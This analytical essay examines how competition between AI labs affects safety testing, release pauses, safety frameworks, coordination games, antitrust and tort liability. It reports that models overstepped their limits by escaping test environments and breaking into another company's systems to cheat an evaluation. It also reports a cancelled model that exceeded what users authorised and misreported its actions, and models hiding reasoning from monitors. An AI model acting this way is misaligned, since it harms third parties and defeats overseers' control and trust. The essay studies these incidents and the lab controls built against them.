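These figures support the conclusion that by 2025 some testers at OpenAI had much less time than their predecessors had with GPT-4. The figures are not directly comparable, because the six months for GPT-4 includes safety training, the one week for GPT-4o covers a single set of tests, and the later figures come mainly from outside evaluators.

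Part of that reduction is a side effect of frequent releases. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT-6 models in September 2026. At that pace, a model that spent six months in testing would be out of date before its launch. Each model also differs less from the last, so there is less new to test. But labs release this often partly because their rivals do, so competition can shorten testing even when no lab decides to skip a test.

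### The code red of December 2025

On 18 November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on many tests. On 1 December Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company was in a "code red" and had to improve ChatGPT quickly. He postponed work on advertising and on agents for shopping and health. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

The evidence that a rival influenced the launch of GPT-5.2 is unusually strong, because Altman wrote the memo before the release and in response to Google. The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had asked for more time to improve the model. The 23 days between Google's launch and OpenAI's were enough for OpenAI to change the release date, the staffing and perhaps some post-training, but not to pretrain a new flagship model.

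Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer business, said that the company had worked on GPT-5.2 for many months and that the code red was not the reason for releasing it that week. Even if the code red did not determine the release date, Altman had clearly rearranged the company's priorities because of Google. But none of this shows that OpenAI cut its safety tests. The employees reportedly wanted time to improve the model, which need not mean making it safer. Competition with Google sped up this launch, but the code red also delayed several other products, including advertising.

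### Claude Mythos Preview

Developers have also held models back. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and said it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to about fifty organisations, including Microsoft and Cisco, so they could repair their software before criminals had a comparable tool. Anthropic released a safer version in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, called that release "deliberately more conservative."

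Most customers therefore waited about two months. Anthropic has not said how much revenue it gave up, but its total revenue still grew by 144% that quarter. A week after the announcement, OpenAI offered a similar model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, only to security professionals it had vetted. Caution may not have been Anthropic's only motive, because it was short of computing power in 2026 and might have struggled to serve a large new model to all its customers.

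Governments can also cause delays, so a late release does not by itself prove a company's restraint. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer.

### OpenAI's pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Astra, a model then in development, was not involved. But early tests suggested it might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

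The company halted several kinds of work over the following months:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| July | Stops frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that can reach the internet, then clears the work job by job |
| July to August | Pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release |
| 7 August | Slows Astra's development because it cannot rule out Critical hacking ability |
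| 28 August | Restarts its largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Early September | Releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | Pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models after one gains limited internet access |
| 28 September | Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October |
| Mid-November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

Astra reached customers less than five weeks after the 7 August warning. OpenAI had not announced a launch date, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that time was delay. The company used the time to strengthen the model's protections. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another set of tests, researchers gave each model very hard hacking exercises and left the surrounding security systems within reach. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into those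 systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research" but doesn't give a sum. It estimates that the new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. If OpenAI spent $1 billion on computing power for monitored use, it would spend about another $200 million on monitoring.

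OpenAI probably lost few sales because of the delay. When Astra came out, customers wanted more of it than the company could supply. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to preserve capacity for existing ones.

Anthropic did not join the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that on 14 August, four days before OpenAI gave details, Anthropic said it would not need to stop work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after staff mistakenly gave them an internet connection. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, so each had a commercial reason to avoid falling behind.

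OpenAI also had reasons to pause that had little to do with restraint. Its models had just broken into another company's systems. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would leave without a pause. Labs compete for researchers as well as customers, and competition for researchers may have made OpenAI more cautious in this case.

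### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of GPT-6 Astra that was to power ChatGPT and its coding agent from October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and one of whether it reported honestly what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour.

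GPT-6.1 is the clearest case of a lab losing a planned launch because of test results. GPT-6.2 Astra took its place two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 was due. Frontier versions on OpenRouter lose about 7% of their share a week, so over seven weeks the older model, GPT-6 Astra, would have lost about 40% of its share if all its customers switched as readily as OpenRouter users. OpenAI's actual loss was almost certainly much smaller, because most ChatGPT users switch less readily and GPT-6 Astra was only about a month old when GPT-6.1 was due.

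Cancelling the model was also partly in OpenAI's commercial interest, because business customers prefer agents that stay within their instructions. The decision is therefore evidence that alignment tests can stop a launch, but weaker evidence that OpenAI will accept a large loss to protect people outside the company.

At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the possibility of a voluntary pause together with other labs, but by late November rivals' new Claude and Gemini models were on the market alongside GPT-6.2 Astra. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the cancellation but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The same leaders could have approved the model under the present arrangement.

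### Unreleased models at work inside the labs

A lab that cancels a release can still use the model to write code, run experiments and produce training material for the next one, so it may advance nearly as fast while its customers wait. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* quotes a post by an OpenAI employee known as roon about the company's decision to withdraw an unreleased model from its own staff for further testing. Roon wrote that OpenAI had given up "internal acceleration" to do this, so staff had evidently been working faster with the model.

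Developers can start using a model internally weeks before they release it. Anthropic's employees had an early version of Mythos in February 2026, about six weeks before the public heard of it. Before giving them access, Anthropic tested the model's alignment for 24 hours, which it had not done with earlier models.

OpenAI's decisions slowed the race to different degrees. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra kept a model from customers but did not by itself stop research. The two training pauses, of 14 and 11 days, slowed the development of later models, though OpenAI continued some smaller training runs during the summer pause. In Gan's model, too, the danger depends on how much computing power labs use to make models more capable, not on how often they sell one.

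Testing before a public launch also comes too late for some harms. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that a model in internal use could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's computers, and that tests before release would not prevent this. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, and Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) reports that OpenAI had intentionally left its safeguards off in that test. Gioino also reports that Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring used on public versions when they hacked three companies.

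Labs have a legitimate reason to switch off safeguards when testing how well a model can hack. If the model refuses, the test would underestimate the danger from someone who got around the refusals. But the test environment then has to contain a capable model without its usual restraints. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said in September 2026 that models inside the labs often have not gone through much safety testing, and that this was potentially a factor in some of the incidents, though he did not say which ones.

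Labs have not always completed outside testing before their employees began using a model widely. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, one company said that outside evaluators had finished the tests for hacking and scheming by then, but not all the other tests. Another said that all the outside testing came afterwards.

#### Employees' fears

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to sell. The claim about power is easy to believe, because an unreleased version of Claude had recently produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years.

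According to these sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

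Two dozen people are a small share of the staff at two large companies, and the most worried may have been the most willing to talk. Their fears about executives are also predictions rather than reports of a decision already made. But their account of the models agrees with what the companies have disclosed. Altman said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment," and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was deceptive.

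Keeping the strongest models internal would remove the danger from criminal customers, but not the danger from the models themselves. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Keeping models internal could also leave rivals and the public guessing how far each lab had got. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, teams were safer when they did not know how far each had got, but a lab that suspects a rival has a hidden lead may assume the worst and hurry.

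#### Safeguards on internal use

Since the break-in, OpenAI has described its internal controls in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) explains that a model and its safeguards must pass a review before each new stage. During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access and has other models try to escape from the test environment. Monitors watch everything that frontier research models do, and staff can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of ordering a halt.

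The pause of 20 September began after monitors, which are among these controls, detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to reach the internet. But the model had reached it before OpenAI knew about the error, and the company does not claim that its test environments are impossible to breach.

Limited use by staff also exposes faults that tests miss. IT Brief New Zealand reported OpenAI's account of how it withdrew employees' access to an unreleased model when problems emerged, turned the failures into new tests, and then restored access to a limited group. OpenAI said it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the several weeks since. A lab in a hurry could learn much less from such a trial, because rare faults take time to appear.

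Outside evaluators have started to examine internal models as well. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR plans to repeat the exercise at intervals instead of waiting for launches, which would avoid the rush before a release date. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that labs should have to document their safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

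Competition could weaken these controls, just as it can weaken tests before a launch. Monitoring uses computing power that a lab could use for research, and a pause delays progress by days. Customers and reporters notice a release date but have no comparable way to notice that a lab skipped an internal review. The companies give METR access to internal models voluntarily, and they approved which private information its report could disclose.

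## Safety promises that depend on what rivals do

Most of the controls that labs place on their models, before and after release, come from rules each lab wrote for itself. A lab publishes these rules as a safety framework and can rewrite them when it likes. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the think tank GovAI.

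Most of the promises in a framework apply only once a model shows a certain dangerous ability. OpenAI tracks three abilities in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. It counts only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

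A lab that keeps a safety promise could lose its lead if its nearest rival is two months behind, but it gives up little if that rival is two years behind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all mention their rivals in their safety frameworks.

### OpenAI's clause and its conditions

A section headed "Marginal risk" allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

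Suppose OpenAI blocks 95% of dangerous questions about weapons, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 60%. OpenAI could then drop to 70% and argue that this adds little danger, since anyone it turns away can go to the rival. The condition that OpenAI keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's stops it from going below 60%, but it also lets the least careful lab set the minimum for everyone else.

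The argument is reasonable for misuse, because a criminal needs only one helpful model. It is much weaker for a model that causes harm by itself. The risk that a rival's agent might break into a power company does not reduce the damage OpenAI's agent could do. OpenAI distinguishes these two dangers elsewhere in the framework, but the clause covers both.

Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The duty to announce an adjustment does not apply to this judgement, though OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases.

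Google DeepMind's promise is vaguer. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, it presents its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that it may adopt them only if other developers do.

OpenAI's oldest promise about rivals is in its 2018 charter, where it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). Keeping this promise would make OpenAI slow down, but OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, so it can always conclude that none does.

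### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic used to make the firmest promise of the three. It described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security, the company wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.

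A footnote near the end weakened this promise. If another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund report that in 2023 the footnote covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and that Anthropic broadened it in the policy's second version, in 2024.

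Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The new version separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry-wide measures, which include security strong enough to stop most governments from stealing a model. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

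Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change to TIME by saying he saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead," as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the policy itself, Anthropic argues at greater length that if careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on the best models.

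Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. Its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not call them safe, but the results did not prove they were dangerous. By the time a slower laboratory study was finished, stronger models had come out. Governments had also done less than the company hoped, and one company might not be able to build some of the higher safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND considers the highest level of security it defines "currently not possible".

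#### What remains of the promise

An appendix lists the cases in which Anthropic still promises to act in response to what its competitors are doing. The first two cases apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. The last row of the table shows the case that the appendix omits.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
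| Every competitor at that level has strong safeguards | Delay until its own are at least as good |
| One competitor has a better safeguard at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close, and at least one competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's second promise is weakest where competitive pressure is strongest, because one competitor without strong safeguards is enough to release Anthropic from it. If four competitors each independently had an 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four did would be 41%.

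Anthropic can still choose to pause, as it made explicit in April after readers had found the wording unclear (Anthropic, 2026). In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Outsiders can learn something about the company's intentions from this statement, but they can't hold the company to it.

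#### The critics and the defence

Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some decided that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have taken it for a binding promise.

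The old promise was formally conditional, because a footnote on page 13 contained an exception. But Anthropic put the promise itself at the front of the document and, as Williams and Freund note, did not correct people who took it as binding.

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's rewritten policy at first but came to accept most of it. They had never thought a pause was likely. They point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. But they still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports. They add that if the problem is that labs cannot act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

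The evidence of competitive pressure is unusually direct here, because Anthropic said in the policy itself that its competitors' likely conduct was the main reason for the change. But the pressure changed a promise about the future, not any existing safeguard. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead, had "not yet arisen".

Its argument also relies on Anthropic being more careful than whoever would overtake it. That may be true, but the staff of any lab can believe the same of their employer. If three labs each think they are the most careful, at least two of them are wrong, but all three have a reason to keep going.

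### When every promise waits for the others

Suppose two labs each promise to keep strong safeguards as long as the other does. Neither has an excuse to weaken its safeguards if both start with strong ones, but neither has to improve if both start with weak ones. The result therefore depends heavily on where the labs start. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic has changed its starting point. Under its old policy, it started with strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals lagged. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

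Small contributions to a risk can also add up. If five labs each add a 2% chance of catastrophe in a year, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they create a chance of nearly 10%.

#### Two firms that can change speed

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In their game, each firm can change its speed at any moment, anywhere from zero to a maximum. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than a firm at full speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster may happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

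A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as safety does. The outcome depends on how the danger compares with the profit from going faster:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or pace.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and constant racing is not.

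Here g is the speed of safety as a fraction of the maximum speed, α is how fast a firm's profit grows when it advances at full speed, and β is how fast its profit shrinks when its rival advances at full speed.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose α is 0.6 a year, β is 0.4 and g is one half, and the firms discount future profits at 25% a year. Suppose also that the hazard is the same at any distance above the safe level. The table shows what each course of action is worth to each firm, in years of current profit, when both start at the edge of safety. The last column is explained below.

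| Yearly chance of disaster while racing | Both race | Both pace | Stable outcome | Longest secrecy that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.0 | 6.7 | Racing | None |
| 11% | 5.9 | 6.7 | Either | 8 months |
| 18% | 4.0 | 6.7 | Either | 3.6 years |
| 33% | 2.2 | 6.7 | Pacing | Any length |

When the chance of disaster is 5% a year, both firms earn more by racing, so they have no reason to want an agreement. In this game, a disaster costs the firms only their profits, and outsiders bear the rest of the harm. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that counted harm to society would pace more readily. With these numbers, pacing starts to benefit the firms only when the chance of disaster reaches about 10% a year.

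At 18%, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about alone. If they are level and one slows down, the other keeps pushing into danger, so the firm that slowed loses profit and is no safer. But if each expects the other to pace, they can keep it up, because each knows that the other would respond to a burst of speed by racing. An agreement could therefore work in this middle range without fines or inspectors, by changing what each firm expects. At 5% it could not, because the threat of a race does not deter a firm that would rather race anyway.

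Above about 26%, a firm in the lead would do better to pause for a while at the limit of what is safe, even if its rival never slows down, because the time without danger is worth more to it than the lead.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If safety advanced at three quarters of the maximum speed, the two dividing lines would fall from about 10% and 26% to about 5% and 14%. But if safety starts too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing because it would have to wait too long for safety to catch up.

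#### Why hidden models make pacing harder

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model. A firm that cheats can race unnoticed until it releases one. If developing safely means moving at half the maximum speed, eight months of secret racing give the cheater a lead equal to four months of progress at full speed. The rival can start racing when it finds out, but the cheater keeps its lead.

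The table's last column gives the longest delay between building and releasing a model at which pacing still holds. At an 11% risk, a delay of eight months is just short enough. At higher risks, cheating is more dangerous to the firm that cheats, so pacing can hold through a longer period of secrecy. But with any delay, racing remains a possible outcome even at the highest risks, though under a looser definition of equilibrium.

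In the game, a hidden model cannot earn money or do harm until it is released. Real hidden models can, in a sense, do both. Labs use them to speed up their own research, and some of these models have broken into other companies' systems during tests. A secret race is therefore probably more dangerous in reality than in the game.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs, such as METR, could shorten the delay. This would deter cheating only if the evaluators told rivals roughly how far a lab had got. Evaluators who report only to the lab itself may make its models safer, but they do not reassure its competitors.

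The game has two firms that agree on how dangerous racing is. The real industry has more firms, including Chinese ones, and its leaders disagree widely about the danger. A lab that puts the risk at 5% and one that puts it at 18% would have trouble coordinating their pace even if each could see everything the other did.

### The joint proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter on pacing. According to Fudenberg and Koh, they urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. They were therefore asking for ways to check and enforce a limit, which the letter itself did not set.

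Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September with an essay, *We must pace the frontier*, which argued for slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Such public statements are useful in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's game, where firms need to know that the others would rather pace. But they required nothing of the four men, and three of their companies had new models on sale within about two months.

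On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, so the agreement does not restrict the speed of AI development. Testing may catch faults, but Gan estimates that audits alone do not slow a race. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. A lab whose promises depend on all its competitors can cite any of those absences as a reason not to keep them.

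#### A limit based on predicting text

The most specific proposal came from Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI on 30 November. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want labs to agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal would restrict capability directly but speed only indirectly, since a lab could move as fast as it liked between limits.

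OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure. Perplexity is e raised to the power of a model's loss, and lower is better. A model with a loss of 2.30 has a perplexity of 10, which means its next-token predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and labs already use loss to plan their training runs, so they could predict before a run whether the model would cross a limit.

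Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

His last objection is strong, since by Epoch AI's estimate post-training for reasoning can already replace most of a model's pretraining. A lab that had reached the limit on perplexity could still make its model more capable through reinforcement learning. Gaming is also a problem, because a lab near the limit would want a bad score. A model that uses longer tokens has to predict more text at each step, so its perplexity per token is higher even if it predicts the text as a whole equally well. Testers could correct for that by measuring perplexity per character, but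 they would need enough access to know what to correct for.

Perplexity is also an odd way to compare models with people. In a 2022 experiment by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small language model of the time. By this measure, AI passed human ability years before it could do most office work.

Kaplan's objections don't refute the main idea. Labs could replace perplexity with a set of tests on real tasks, though they would argue more about which tests to include. They would still have to agree on who judges whether a lab's safeguards are adequate.

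### The antitrust obstacle

Labs that agree to slow down may be breaking US antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint decision to delay new models looks much like an agreement to restrict output. Felstead also sees possible problems with price fixing, dividing up markets, and sharing commercially sensitive information. To coordinate a slowdown, labs would have to tell rivals how capable their next models are, which is commercially sensitive information.

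Good intentions are a poor defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the US Supreme Court heard a case about a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

Some kinds of cooperation carry much less risk. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and six large companies share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Neither arrangement keeps a product from customers. A shared promise to pause at a danger threshold is much harder to defend, though Felstead includes it among the useful forms of cooperation.

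Uncertainty about antitrust law may deter labs from cooperating on safety even where a court would side with them. Until 2024, the US antitrust agencies had joint guidelines on how competitors could work together. That year, Anthropic asked for new guidance on safety cooperation. Felstead proposes either such guidance or a law modelled on existing protections for joint research. A government could also avoid the problem by ordering the delay itself, since companies that obey a rule have not made an agreement with each other.

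Antitrust law may partly explain why labs make conditional promises, because a lab can publish a promise to match its rivals' safeguards without discussing it with them. But the law cannot explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, because it does not stop a company from slowing down on its own.

### Do the leaders want to hold back cheaper rivals?

Critics suspect that the leading labs want rules because the rules would protect them. Fudenberg and Koh cite two such critics, the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz. Horowitz's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, backs AI start-ups, so he has a stake in the outcome, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

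The charge is most convincing for rules that cost every developer the same amount. Suppose every developer had to pay $5 million for an outside review. OpenAI's sales, at their recent pace, would cover that in a little over an hour, while a start-up with sales of $20 million a year would need three months. Lawmakers can address this by exempting small developers, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing them unnecessary burdens.

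A limit on the most capable models works differently, because it stops the leaders first. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leading firm gives up its lead by waiting for the other to catch up. That would be an expensive way for Anthropic or OpenAI to protect itself, because both need revenue from better models to pay for the computing power they have reserved. If cheaper rivals caught up at the limit, the leaders would have to compete on price.

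Developers that publish their models' weights have a better reason to worry. They can keep a model below a capability limit as easily as anyone else, but they cannot monitor or cut off people who have already downloaded it. If developers needed those controls to go past the limit, open developers would have to stop there while closed ones continued. The best open models were recently only four months behind the best closed ones, so they would reach the limit soon after the leaders did. The rule might be justified, because nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. But it would also remove the competitors that do most to keep the leaders' prices down.

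## Legal responsibility for design and release choices

A lab can change its own safety framework, but not the law that applies when its model hurts someone. In the United States, that law is mostly tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Judges have developed it case by case, and it differs by state. People who sue over a chatbot's design or release rely mainly on two branches of tort law, negligence and product liability.

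### Negligence and industry custom

To win a negligence case, an injured person has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable developer would have been, and that this caused the injury. A lab in close competition can often respond that its rivals did the same.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court considered whether following common industry practice protects a company from liability. Two tugboats left Virginia for New York in March 1928 with barges of coal, and two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. Radio forecasts would have warned the crews to take shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver, and few tug owners supplied one at the time. The court still held the owner liable because a receiver was cheap and useful. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

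A lab can use common practice as evidence that it was careful, but a court may decide that the whole industry was careless. Common practice can also count against a lab that omits a safeguard every rival uses, because the lab will have trouble arguing that the omission was reasonable.

In a 1947 case about another barge, Hand expressed the standard of reasonable care as a formula. Suppose a precaution costs B, and without it there is a probability P of a loss L. Omitting the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. Courts seldom do the arithmetic, but they weigh all three factors.

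### Design defects

Under product liability law, even a careful manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product. A design defect is a flaw in the design of the whole product line rather than a fault in one item. To prove one, the injured person in many states has to show that a feasible alternative design would have reduced the danger at a reasonable cost.

Claims are easier to prove in California, where most of the suits against OpenAI are pending. A claimant can show either that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect or that its design caused the injury. In the second case, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

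### A chatbot released without its lookup tool

Suppose a lab has built a tool that checks its chatbot's answers about medicines against an official register. Connecting the tool to the new model would take three more weeks, and a rival is about to launch, so the lab releases the chatbot without the tool. A user asks whether two of his medicines are safe to take together. The chatbot wrongly answers yes, and he ends up in hospital.

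He sues for negligence first. The lab could foresee that people would act on such answers, so a court would probably find a duty of care. To judge whether the lab was careless, suppose the chatbot answers 100 million questions about medicines a year and each lookup costs 2.5 cents, so using the tool would cost $2.5 million a year. Without it, one answer in a million leads to a serious injury that costs $200,000. The tool would prevent 60 of the 100 injuries a year and save $12 million, which is more than it costs, so by Hand's formula the lab should have used it.

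Most of the sales the lab would have lost during the delay would have gone to its rival, so even if the lab argues that they were worth another $30 million, losing them would have done society little harm. The lab could also have launched on time with a chatbot that declined questions about combining medicines until the tool was ready.

The user must then prove that the lack of the tool more likely than not caused his injury. Since the tool would have prevented 60% of such injuries, he has a reasonable case. If it would have prevented only 40%, all 100 victims might lose, because each would probably have been injured anyway. A victim could improve his chances by having the lab rerun his own question with the tool connected.

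In a product liability claim, the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness, but he does have to prove that the chatbot is a product. He can easily show that an alternative design was feasible, because the lab had already built it. The lab can still argue that lookups slow the chatbot down, or that they do not prevent every error, as was the case with the legal research tools.

Competition with a rival has little bearing on whether a design was defective. It matters more for negligence, and most for punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish the defendant. In California, punitive damages require clear evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. An email in which a manager dismissed a known danger to meet a launch date could therefore greatly increase the damages.

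### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app for chatting with AI characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using it in April 2023 and killed himself in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with one of the characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Megan Garcia's claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. At that stage a court assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so the court made no finding about what caused her son's death.

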